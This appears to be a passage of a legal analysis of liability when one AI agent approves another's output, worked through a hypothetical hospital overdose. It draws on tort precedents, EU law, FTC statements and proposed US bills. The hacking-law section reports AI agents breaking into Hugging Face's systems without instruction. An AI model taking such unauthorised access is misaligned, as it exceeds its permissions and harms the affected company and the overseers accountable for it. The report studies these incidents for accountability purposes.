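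The Court held that the officers were immune from damages. It said the approvals were "certainly pertinent" to whether the officers could reasonably have believed the warrant was valid, though not decisive. To rule against the officers, the Court said, it would have to find the supervisor, the prosecutor and the magistrate plainly incompetent too. Justice Kagan, who dissented in part, objected that the police and the prosecutor belonged to the same team, and that counting their approvals would let teammates "confer immunity on each other" for unreasonable conduct.

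Both cases concern qualified immunity, which protects public officials from damages unless they were plainly incompetent or knowingly broke the law. Private companies have no such protection and are liable for ordinary carelessness. The causation ruling in *Malley* applies well to the hospital case because it is based on general tort law. *Messerschmidt* applies less directly. A company could use it to argue that it was careful because it obtained a competent review, but the strength of that argument depends on the review.

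In *Messerschmidt*, the application set out the relevant facts truthfully, and only a close reading would have revealed any defect. The Court distinguished the earlier *Groh v. Ramirez*, where the warrant failed to list any items to be seized and anyone could have seen the mistake at a glance. A tenfold overdose of a common drug looks more like the mistake in *Groh*. The hospital would have a better argument if the dose was dangerous only for a patient with an unusual test result and the hospital had given the checker that result. Kagan's objection would apply if one company had built both systems, especially since related models tend to make the same mistakes.

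### What an independent investigation changes

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) involved an approver who relied on a biased report. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist whose immediate supervisor and her boss resented his military duties. The supervisor gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that Staub said she had invented. Her boss later reported that he had violated the warning's terms, which Staub said was false. The vice president of human resources, who did not share their hostility, read Staub's personnel file and fired him. A jury awarded him $57,640 under a federal law against discrimination based on military service.

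The appeals court ruled for the hospital because the vice president had not relied entirely on the two supervisors. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that under general tort law, a later decision-maker's judgment does not stop an earlier person's act from being a proximate cause, and an injury can have several proximate causes. It also held that the vice president's decision was not a superseding cause, which must have an independent origin and be unforeseeable. The Court left open whether Staub's verdict should be reinstated or the hospital should get a new trial, because the jury instructions did not quite match the rule.

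The hospital had argued that an independent investigation should always protect the employer. The Court rejected that rule and made the effect depend on what the investigation established. If the employer fires someone for reasons unrelated to the biased report, it is not liable, though under this statute the employer must prove that the reasons were unrelated. If the investigator takes the report into account without determining that the dismissal was justified apart from it, the report may still be a cause of the dismissal. An investigator who relies on facts from the biased supervisor in effect delegates the fact-finding to that supervisor.

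Justice Alito agreed with the outcome but would have given investigations more weight. If the decision-maker rubber-stamps a recommendation, Alito would treat the employer as having delegated the decision to whoever made the recommendation. If the decision-maker learns that the information may be tainted, investigates reasonably and finds too little evidence to dispute it, he would not hold the employer liable. He compared this to a trial, where a judge who believes a witness is still the one deciding the case.

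Suppose the hospital's checking agent looks only at the order and the ordering agent's explanation, which says that the patient weighs 90 kg. On the majority's reasoning, the ordering agent has done the fact-finding, and the approval does not break the causal link between that agent's error and the injury. OpenAI's Codex reviewer can avoid this by running its own read-only checks, but it rarely does.

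Now suppose the checking agent opens the chart, where a nurse has recorded the wrong weight, and uses that weight to calculate that 50 mg is correct. The ordering agent reached the same figure by misplacing a decimal point. A properly working ordering agent would have read the same chart and also proposed 50 mg, so the ordering agent's developer could argue that the defect made no difference. The checking agent's investigation helps this developer because it uncovered a separate reason for the dose, and the hospital would then be responsible for the error in the chart.

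*Staub* is a limited precedent here because it involved intentional discrimination and everyone who contributed to the dismissal worked for the defendant. Its discussion of proximate cause is still useful when different companies run the proposer and the approver, but a court could not automatically attribute one company's mistake to the other.

### Rules for doctors and pharmacists

Medicine has long had second checkers, and its rules differ on how they affect the first party's duties. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. The learned intermediary rule shifts this duty for prescription drugs, so the manufacturer can usually satisfy it by warning the physician, who knows the patient and decides whether the drug is suitable.

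*Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn* (2019), a note by the law firm Wilson Elser, describes an Illinois case that applied the rule to a pharmacy. A patient took the stomach drug Reglan from 2008 to 2014 and developed tardive dyskinesia, an incurable disorder. The court held that the pharmacy had no duty to warn customers about side effects that could occur in anyone who takes a drug.

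The checking agent's developer might make a similar argument if it had told the hospital that its product could not see kidney results. That warning could shift much of the fault to a hospital that ignored it. But the rule assumes that a trained professional receives the warning and can apply it to the individual patient. If one developer's software passes the warning only to another developer's software, no such professional has received it. The rule also covers only warnings, so it would not excuse the developer of a dose checker that did not catch a dose it was supposed to.

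For controlled substances such as opioids, a federal regulation, 21 CFR 1306.04, makes the prescriber responsible for prescribing properly and gives the pharmacist who fills the prescription a "corresponding responsibility". If a pharmacist knowingly fills a prescription that has no legitimate medical purpose, both can face penalties. The regulation does not cover ordinary dosing errors or decide who pays damages, but it is a good model for an approval step because neither party can use the other's decision as an excuse.

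### When a company promises to check

Judge Jansen's (1996) decision for the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Baker v. Arbor Drugs, Inc.* may be the closest precedent to the hospital case. Robert Baker took the antidepressant Parnate. A doctor whose notes showed this prescribed a decongestant that is dangerous to combine with Parnate. Baker went to his usual pharmacy, where the computer detected the conflict and printed a letter "I" on the label. The pharmacist testified that she never saw an alert, probably because a technician had overridden it, and that she would not have filled the prescription if she had known about the Parnate. Baker took both drugs and had a stroke.

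The trial court held that the pharmacy owed Baker no duty and that liability lay with the doctor. This had some support in case law, since Michigan courts had held that pharmacists generally do not have to monitor the drugs a customer takes. But Jansen held that the pharmacy had voluntarily taken on a duty. It had installed a system to detect interactions and advertised that the system would protect its customers, so it had to use the system with due care. The decision also revived claims for fraud and under a consumer protection statute. A supervisor had testified that the system was new, incomplete and still being tested when the pharmacy advertised it. The case went back to the trial court without a finding that the pharmacy had been negligent.

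In *Baker*, the automated check worked and a person probably cancelled its result, while in the hospital case the check failed. The hospital's duty would be similar to the pharmacy's. If the hospital tells patients that an AI system checks every order for dangerous doses, it has to take reasonable care in running that system, including how its staff respond to alerts. The doctor's mistake in *Baker* did not relieve the pharmacy of its duty, nor did that duty excuse the doctor, who settled.

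If a pharmacy's duty depends on its advertising, the pharmacy has a reason to say less about its safety systems. In a later Michigan Court of Appeals case (2005), a judge writing separately would have extended the holding.

The developer of the checking agent is in a different position because it made no promise to the patient. It might also argue that it did not create the danger, since the overdose came from another company's product. Writing for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *Charles Grogan v. Daniel Uggla*, Justice Page (2017) accepted a similar argument. A home inspector hired by a buyer had reported problems with the floor of a second-storey deck but not with its railing, which the builder had attached with nails meant for interior work. The railing later collapsed, and a guest fell and was badly hurt.

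The court held that the inspector was not liable to the guest. Someone who misses a hazard has not created it, so the inspector had no automatic duty to everyone who might later use the deck. Any duty had to come from what the inspector had undertaken to do. One justice dissented and another dissented in part.

The rule on undertakings is § 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which § 43 of the Third updates. It applies to someone who provides a service to another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect a third person. If the provider is careless, the third person can recover for physical harm in any of three situations:

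1. The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
2. The provider had undertaken to perform a duty that its customer owed to the third person.
3. The harm happened because the customer or the third person relied on the service.

A developer that sells a dose checker to hospitals can hardly deny that the checker is meant to protect patients. If the hospital stopped having pharmacists review routine orders because it had bought the checker, the patient can argue that the hospital relied on it. The patient can also argue that the developer took over part of the hospital's duty to verify doses, though the developer's contract may say that it did not. If the hospital kept its pharmacists and added the checker as an extra precaution, the case against the developer is weaker. An investigator should therefore find out what the hospital stopped doing when it installed the checker.

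The wording of an approval may matter too. Under § 311 of the Restatement (Second), a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable if someone reasonably acts on it and a third person suffers physical harm. Tennessee had not adopted this rule, and the court in Page found that it would not help the guest anyway, because the inspector had never said that the railing was safe. The court contrasted this with the Restatement's example of an inspector who certifies a defective boiler as safe. An agent that reports "dose within safe range" resembles the boiler inspector. An agent that reports only "no rule violated" makes a narrower statement, which may be true even if the dose is unsafe.

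### From last clear chance to shares of fault

Earlier courts were more willing to blame a single party. Goldberg and Zipursky describe the "final cause" approach, under which a court treated the last wrongdoer before an injury as its cause. In their example, a train engineer fails to sound the horn, and a careless driver pushes another car into the train's path. Even if the horn would have prevented the collision, the engineer would escape liability because the careless driver acted later.

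Victims faced a similarly absolute rule, contributory negligence, under which a victim who was even slightly careless could recover nothing. Courts softened this with the doctrine of last clear chance, usually traced to *Davies v. Mann*, an English case from 1842. The plaintiff had left a donkey on the highway with its forefeet tied, and the defendant's wagon ran into it. The plaintiff could still recover because the defendant could have avoided the collision by driving properly. The doctrine helped many victims, but it moved the whole loss onto the party with the last opportunity to prevent it.

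The argument that responsibility centers on the approving software, because it could have rejected the proposal, resembles the doctrine of last clear chance. Comparative fault has since replaced that doctrine in most American states. The jury now assigns each party at fault a percentage, and a victim's own share reduces the award. Having the last opportunity to prevent the injury can still increase a party's share, but everyone else's carelessness now counts too. In *Garcia*, for instance, the company that left out the partition received 45% of the fault even though a criminal committed the final act.

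Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, the jury's percentages must add up to 100%, and they also reflect how careless each party was.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the checking agent's developer and 20% to the ordering agent's developer. The checking agent's developer is insolvent and has no insurance.

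Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The hospital pays $500,000, the ordering agent's developer pays $200,000, and the patient loses the insolvent company's $300,000 share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any liable defendant. That defendant can seek contribution (repayment of the others' shares), but it will get nothing from the insolvent company. Some states divide the insolvent company's share among the remaining defendants in proportion to their fault. The hospital and the ordering agent's developer would then split the $300,000 five to two.

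| | Several liability | Joint and several, patient collects from the hospital | Joint and several, missing share divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (50%) | $500,000 | $800,000 | $714,286 |
| Checking agent's developer (30%, insolvent) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordering agent's developer (20%) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $285,714 |
| Patient receives | $700,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The middle column assumes that the hospital pays first and recovers $200,000 from the ordering agent's developer. If the patient collected from that developer instead, the developer would recover $500,000 from the hospital and end up paying $500,000 for 20% of the fault. Critics of joint and several liability usually object that a defendant can pay more than its share in this way. Defenders usually reply that somebody has to bear the missing share, and a careless company should bear it before an innocent patient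 does. Many states use a mixed rule, for example one that makes only defendants above a certain percentage of fault liable for the whole loss.

The choice of rule also affects how a deployer sets up its approval step. Suppose the jury would have assigned 70% of the fault to the hospital and 30% to the ordering agent's developer if the hospital had run its own check. Both can pay, so the patient would receive the full $1 million. If the hospital instead hires an outside company to run the check, and that company has no money, the hospital's bill under several liability falls from $700,000 to $500,000 and the patient receives $300,000 less. Under joint and several liability, the hospital would have good reason to make sure the company was insured before hiring it.

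### Systems that combine at run time

So far the hospital has chosen both systems in advance. Srinivasan, in a 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, considers what happens when an agent chooses another agent during a task. Company X's agent might hand a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and no person would have selected that combination.

This is a problem for the component-parts doctrine in product liability. A company that makes a sound component, such as a standard valve, is generally not liable just because another manufacturer built it into a dangerous machine. The component maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a design and the integration made the product defective. The doctrine therefore assumes there is an assembler who chose the parts and could test them together.

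Srinivasan points out that the components in a multi-agent system are not fixed in advance. A court would have to decide whether the developer of the coordinating agent is the assembler, although that developer never specified which other agents the coordinating agent would use. Company Z may not have known that its agent was part of a medical system, and the deployer may not know which agents took part.

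The doctrine fits the basic hospital case reasonably well. The hospital selected the ordering agent and the checking agent, connected them to the cabinet and could have tested the combination. It did the work of an assembler, and a court could judge that work under ordinary negligence, even though the hospital may not legally be a manufacturer. The doctrine fits much less well if the ordering agent picks its own checker from an online directory. Each product might work as described, and the overdose might happen because one agent sends the dose in milligrams and the other reads it as micrograms. No company would have designed that connection, and a court might reasonably hold responsible whoever let the agent choose its partners without limits.

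Proving who caused the harm is also difficult. Srinivasan argues that without a record of the instructions and data that passed between the agents, a plaintiff would find it nearly impossible to show which agent caused the harm, and a court would have no evidence for dividing the fault. Under joint and several liability, a patient who can prove that one solvent company's carelessness caused the injury can collect the full amount from it, even if the exact percentages of fault are doubtful. But the patient still has to prove carelessness and causation against at least one defendant.

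Srinivasan wants legislators to require records of each handoff and to choose a rule for dividing liability between developers. The options include joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the coordinating agent's developer is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would give the patient someone to sue, and that developer probably knows more than the patient about how its agent chooses other agents. But the presumption could also be unfair, because the developer of a careful coordinator might have to pay when it cannot find out what another company's agent did.

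### Whether tort law needs replacing

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that existing tort law can handle most AI systems because they are largely similar to traditional products. Many legal scholars disagree because they think AI is too unpredictable and opaque. Herbosch uses law and economics to assess which liability rules would produce the greatest overall benefit. He thinks the law needs specific refinements for very complex or opaque systems, and for systems whose benefits go largely to people other than those who would pay for the harm.

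Product liability traditionally distinguishes a manufacturing defect, in which an item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, which affects every item of that type. A plaintiff claiming a manufacturing defect does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, while a design claim often requires proof that a safer design was available. Herbosch acknowledges that the categories do not fit AI neatly, but argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would make the patient's case easier if the checking agent missed the overdose because its training data contained almost no examples of that drug. The developer could object that every copy of the model has the same gap, which sounds more like a design defect.

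Herbosch also compares uncertainty about what an AI system caused with the same problem in medical malpractice cases, where it is often unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Courts have found ways to deal with this, such as allowing patients in some American states to recover damages for the loss of a chance of a better outcome.

The same approach could apply to an approver. Suppose the hospital carelessly left its checking agent switched off, and tests show that the agent catches 40% of similar overdoses. Under the ordinary rule, the patient cannot recover for this mistake, because the agent would more likely than not have missed the overdose. A court that compensated for the lost chance could award 40% of the $1 million loss, or $400,000. The patient's lawyers would need the catch rate for that type of order, which they could probably get only from the hospital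 or the developer.

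## What statutes, regulators and contracts already settle

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has changed one part of this tort law by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

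This rule covers all three companies in the hospital case, because each developer built one of the systems and the hospital used both. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), presents the law as a way to ensure accountability, but the law does not make anyone liable by itself, and the patient still has to prove a case under ordinary law. An analysis by the California Legislature discusses the bill alongside the state's general negligence rule. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

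Defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The ordering agent's developer can therefore blame the checking agent's developer or the hospital. But it probably can't blame the checking agent itself, because software isn't a person or a legal entity. The developer has to name a company and show what that company did wrong.

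The line between autonomy and foreseeability may be hard to draw. A developer is forbidden to argue that the agent acted on its own but can argue that no careful company could have predicted a tenfold error, and both arguments may rest on the same evidence.

The section also doesn't divide the loss between the companies, though an older California law, Proposition 51, partly does. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. Suppose the patient's $1 million loss is $600,000 economic and $400,000 non-economic, and the checking agent's developer, with 30% of the fault, is insolvent. The patient can collect the full $600,000 from the other two companies but only 70% of the $400,000, for a total of $880,000.

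### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the developer's own servers. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

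If the hospital is in the EU and both agents came onto the market after that date, an agent is defective when it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. An ordering agent that misplaces decimal points would very probably fail this test. Whether the checking agent fails depends on its purpose. A dose checker should catch a tenfold overdose of a common drug, but a product that only confirms stock levels is not meant to.

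When assessing a product, courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that will be connected to it. If one agent sends a dose in milligrams and another reads it as micrograms, neither developer can defend its product by considering it in isolation.

When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the patient can collect the whole amount from any of them. A manufacturer also owes no less when a third party's act or omission contributed to the damage. So the ordering agent's developer would owe the patient the full loss despite the checker's approval, even if the checker approved almost everything and the hospital carelessly relied on it. The developer could then try to recover part of that amount from the hospital or the other developer under national law.

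The directive usually doesn't apply to the hospital, because it is a user, not a manufacturer. The hospital can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A company that sells the two agents as a single package is the manufacturer of that package and can be sued. If the ordering agent picks its own checker during a task, there may be no manufacturer of the combination to sue.

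The directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove a claim. Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

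A manufacturer can avoid liability in most countries by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably rely on this defence, but it will be hard to use for a weakness that a seeded test would have revealed. The directive compensates only natural persons, so the hospital that ordered 4,000 boxes of gloves could not claim under it. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used for professional purposes.

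### Provider and deployer duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it (or has it developed) and sells it under its own name, and its deployer, which uses it. The most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems. A dose checker would probably be one, because EU law is likely to treat it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

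| Duty for a high-risk system | Who has it | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy and explain the system's limits | Provider | Tell the hospital that the checker cannot see kidney results |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Provider | Give a pharmacist a way to understand and stop an order |
| Follow the instructions and supply suitable input data, where the deployer controls the data | Deployer | Connect the checker to the patient's chart if the instructions require it |
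| Assign oversight to competent people with enough authority | Deployer | Name a pharmacist who can overrule both agents |

The Act requires oversight by natural persons, so a hospital could not comply by having one AI system approve another's orders. It also requires providers to make the people overseeing a system aware of automation bias. Naming a pharmacist as the overseer would satisfy the Act's wording more easily than its purpose, because people caught few errors in the experiments on human reviewers.

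A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the hospital wrote instructions that turned a general reviewer agent into a dose checker, it could become the agent's provider.

The original Act applied the high-risk duties to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments moved that date to August 2028. An overdose in December 2026 would fall before either date, so these duties would not yet apply. For other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the proposal moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027.

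Authorities enforce the Act mainly with fines, and it gives the patient no claim for damages. But once the duties apply, a breach could help the patient's claim under the Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. A claim against the hospital for careless deployment would still depend on national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier, but dropped it in 2025.

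### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The United States has no federal equivalent of either EU law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has said that its existing powers cover AI agents. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* (Zweifel-Keegan) reports that on 25 September 2026 FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He regards humanlike language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) also reports that he holds human operators accountable.

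This agrees with agency law, which treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it. That treatment settles less when two tools are involved. The physician told the ordering agent to prepare a prescription, and the hospital told the checking agent to review it, but nobody told either agent to give the patient ten times the right dose. Under Ferguson's comparison, the software is not to blame, but it remains unclear whether the physician, the hospital or the developers are.

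Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies now face a de facto federal standard and will need logs that cannot be altered, showing who authorised each task and with what permissions and limits. This is a commentator's prediction of how the FTC will act, and the agency has not made it a rule.

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson has read the ban on unfairness narrowly. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury, and that other people's possible misuse of a general tool was not enough. The FTC later cancelled the order against Rytr. On this view, the developer of an approver would face little legal risk under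 the unfairness ban just because its product might miss something.

Deception is a more likely basis for a case. If the checking agent's developer advertised that its product catches dangerous doses but had never measured how often it does, the FTC could challenge the advertising, much as the pharmacy's advertising counted against it in *Baker*. The patient could not bring that case, because the FTC Act does not allow private lawsuits.

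The FTC has begun investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). In October, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, so it does not establish that either company broke the law.

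### Intent in American hacking law

Criminal law is harder to apply than consumer protection law because many crimes require a guilty state of mind. The problem became urgent after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee that reports of the incident would read like a criminal indictment if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

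The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires intentional access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No person at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not consider a CFAA charge under the law's present wording. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, thinks the argument that a company lacked intent weakens with each incident, because a company that has seen its agents hack before can no longer say it did not know they could. But knowing that agents might hack again is different from intending a particular break-in, so Kajunju's reasoning would fit a recklessness standard better than the CFAA's present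 intent standard.

A federal appeals court addressed a related question in Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for users. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the court rejected a preliminary order against Perplexity and held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), though deciding which person is difficult.

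An AI approver can make criminal intent even harder to prove. Suppose an agent asks to log in to another company's server with a password it has found. A human reviewer who recognises that the password is stolen and clicks "approve" has the knowledge that a prosecutor needs to prove. If a reviewer agent approves the same request, there may be no person with that knowledge, and so no defendant with criminal intent, though the deployer could still be negligent.

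Civil cases may test some of these limits sooner. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). It wants an injunction against unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### What pending bills would change

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to amend the CFAA through an AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's plan would hold AI companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.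 A developer would face both if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

The developer's test is stricter than the operator's because it includes what the developer should have known. Under that test, a developer that ran every risky command past a reviewer would have a good argument that its precautions were reasonable if the reviewer had a high catch rate, and a poor one if the rate was low. It is less clear how the bill would treat a company that supplied only the reviewer, since a program that answers yes or no may not count as an agent capable of hacking. The bill would not cover the overdosed patient's case, because it concerns hacking.

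Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). A good approver would then reduce the number of accidents a developer had to pay for, but the developer would still be responsible for any that happened. If the proposer and the approver had different developers, those developers could still dispute whose system had caused the harm.

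LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes Ohm's proposal to hold both developers and deployers strictly liable when a cyber incident involving AI causes death or serious physical injury. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness. Ohm also suggested letting people sue either of them under the CFAA for losses from an AI agent's attack. An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would instead classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

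### Whether existing liability law is enough

The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety.

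There is a reasonable case for this. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it usually knows more about its product than a regulator does. Courts can also judge a new arrangement, such as one AI system checking another, without waiting for legislation. Ohm himself told the senators that the common law is flexible enough to apply old liability principles to new situations, though he expects "a lot of confusing case law" if Congress does nothing.

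Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

In the hospital case, if a pharmacist employed by the hospital carelessly approved the 50 mg order, the hospital would have to pay even if it had chosen, trained and supervised the pharmacist well, because employers are liable for torts that employees commit at work. If the checking agent makes the same mistake, no employee has been careless, so the patient must show that the hospital or a developer was itself careless, or that a product was legally defective. The patient would find it harder to win if everyone had tested the checker properly and it caught 95% of overdoses but missed this one, because that would be evidence that the companies were careful.

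AB 316 does not close this gap, because a defendant that took reasonable care does not need the autonomy defence. Herbosch's proposal to treat some AI failures as manufacturing defects might close part of it, and so would strict liability for developers. But under strict liability, a developer could have to pay for an accident that the deployer's settings helped to cause. As Eastland notes, developers and deployers both shape what a model does. Giving developers a right to recover money from the deployer would answer much of that objection.

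Existing law can deal with the many versions of the hospital case in which somebody was careless. Weil's objection is strongest when nobody was careless. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies can decide much of this by contract before an accident. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims, such as lawsuits by patients.

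Take the earlier 50–30–20 division of fault, but suppose that all three companies can pay and the patient collects the full $1 million from the hospital. The hospital then seeks repayment from the others:

| Who finally bears the loss | No special terms | Checking agent's developer capped at $100,000 | Hospital indemnifies the checking agent's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | $500,000 | $700,000 | $800,000 |
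| Checking agent's developer | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Ordering agent's developer | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Patient receives | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The second column applies only if the cap covers the hospital's claim for repayment, which depends on the cap's wording. The jury's findings about fault are the same in every column. A hospital that signs the indemnity agrees to pay for the checker's mistakes, even though the checker's developer is better placed to fix them. That weakens the developer's incentive to improve the product.

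These terms do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them. The patient can still sue the checking agent's developer for the full loss. The developer cannot use its contract with the hospital as a defence and can only ask the hospital to honour the indemnity afterwards. The terms do not bind the ordering agent's developer either, so if it paid the patient $1 million, it could seek $300,000 from the checking agent's developer despite the cap.

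A waiver that a company adds to the admission form may not bind the patient. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required a patient to sign, because people who need treatment have little choice but to sign. The EU's Product Liability Directive also bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

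Contracts can still hurt the patient indirectly, because a patient who wins in court can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. The "liability firebreaks" in *Intelligent AI Delegation* also work only if the company that accepts the liability has the money or insurance to cover it.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions in January 2026 for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management policies, covering any use, deployment or development of AI. Under Verisk's narrower wording, an insurer might cover an overdose that a fixed rule approved but not one that a language model approved. If a language model wrote the order, the insurer could try to exclude the claim regardless of what approved it.

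Before it connects the checking agent to the cabinet, the hospital should therefore ask both developers for proof of insurance that covers AI errors, and read the exclusions in its own policies. If a small developer indemnifies the hospital but its insurer excludes AI claims, the hospital could still end up paying that developer's share as well as its own.

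## How an intermediary changes whom people blame

Statutes and contracts still leave much to people's judgement. The hospital's investigators write the first account of the overdose, a jury divides the fault, and a manager decides whether anyone loses a job. Experiments suggest that people blame the party that set up a chain of decisions less harshly when someone else acts between that party and the harm. People may also blame the nearest human for a failure they could hardly have prevented. In this case, the hospital would benefit from the leniency, and a pharmacist who clicked "release" might get too much of the blame.

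### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, choose an unfair split that gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 each to the other two, or make the second player decide. One of the two players disadvantaged by the unfair split could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. They used these deductions to measure whom people held responsible.

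In the main version, with 144 students, first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. Other versions changed the rules of delegation:

| Version | First player's loss after choosing the unfair split | First player's loss if it followed delegation | Second player's loss if it followed delegation |
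|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation to the second player | 4.27 | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The same game over ten rounds | 3.43 | 0.86 | 3.09 |
| Unfair split possible only through delegation | – | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| Delegation to a computerised die | 4.64 | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Some of this leniency is reasonable. In the main version, 12 of the 20 second players who received the decision chose the fair split, so delegating did less harm on average than choosing the unfair split. But this difference in risk does not fully explain the results. The die produced the unfair split 40% of the time, the same rate as the second players, yet first players lost more than twice as much after delegating to the die as after delegating to a person. Players in the main version did not know the 40% figure and may have expected people to choose the unfair split less often. Even so, the most likely explanation is that blame moves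 more easily to someone who could have chosen differently.

An AI approver may give reasons, as a human colleague would, but like equipment, it cannot pay damages or lose its job. How much it reduces the blame jurors place on the hospital may depend on whether they think of it as a colleague or as equipment.

Luck also affected the deductions. First players who used the die lost 2.98 points if the roll produced the unfair split and 0.56 if it produced the fair one, although they had made the same decision.

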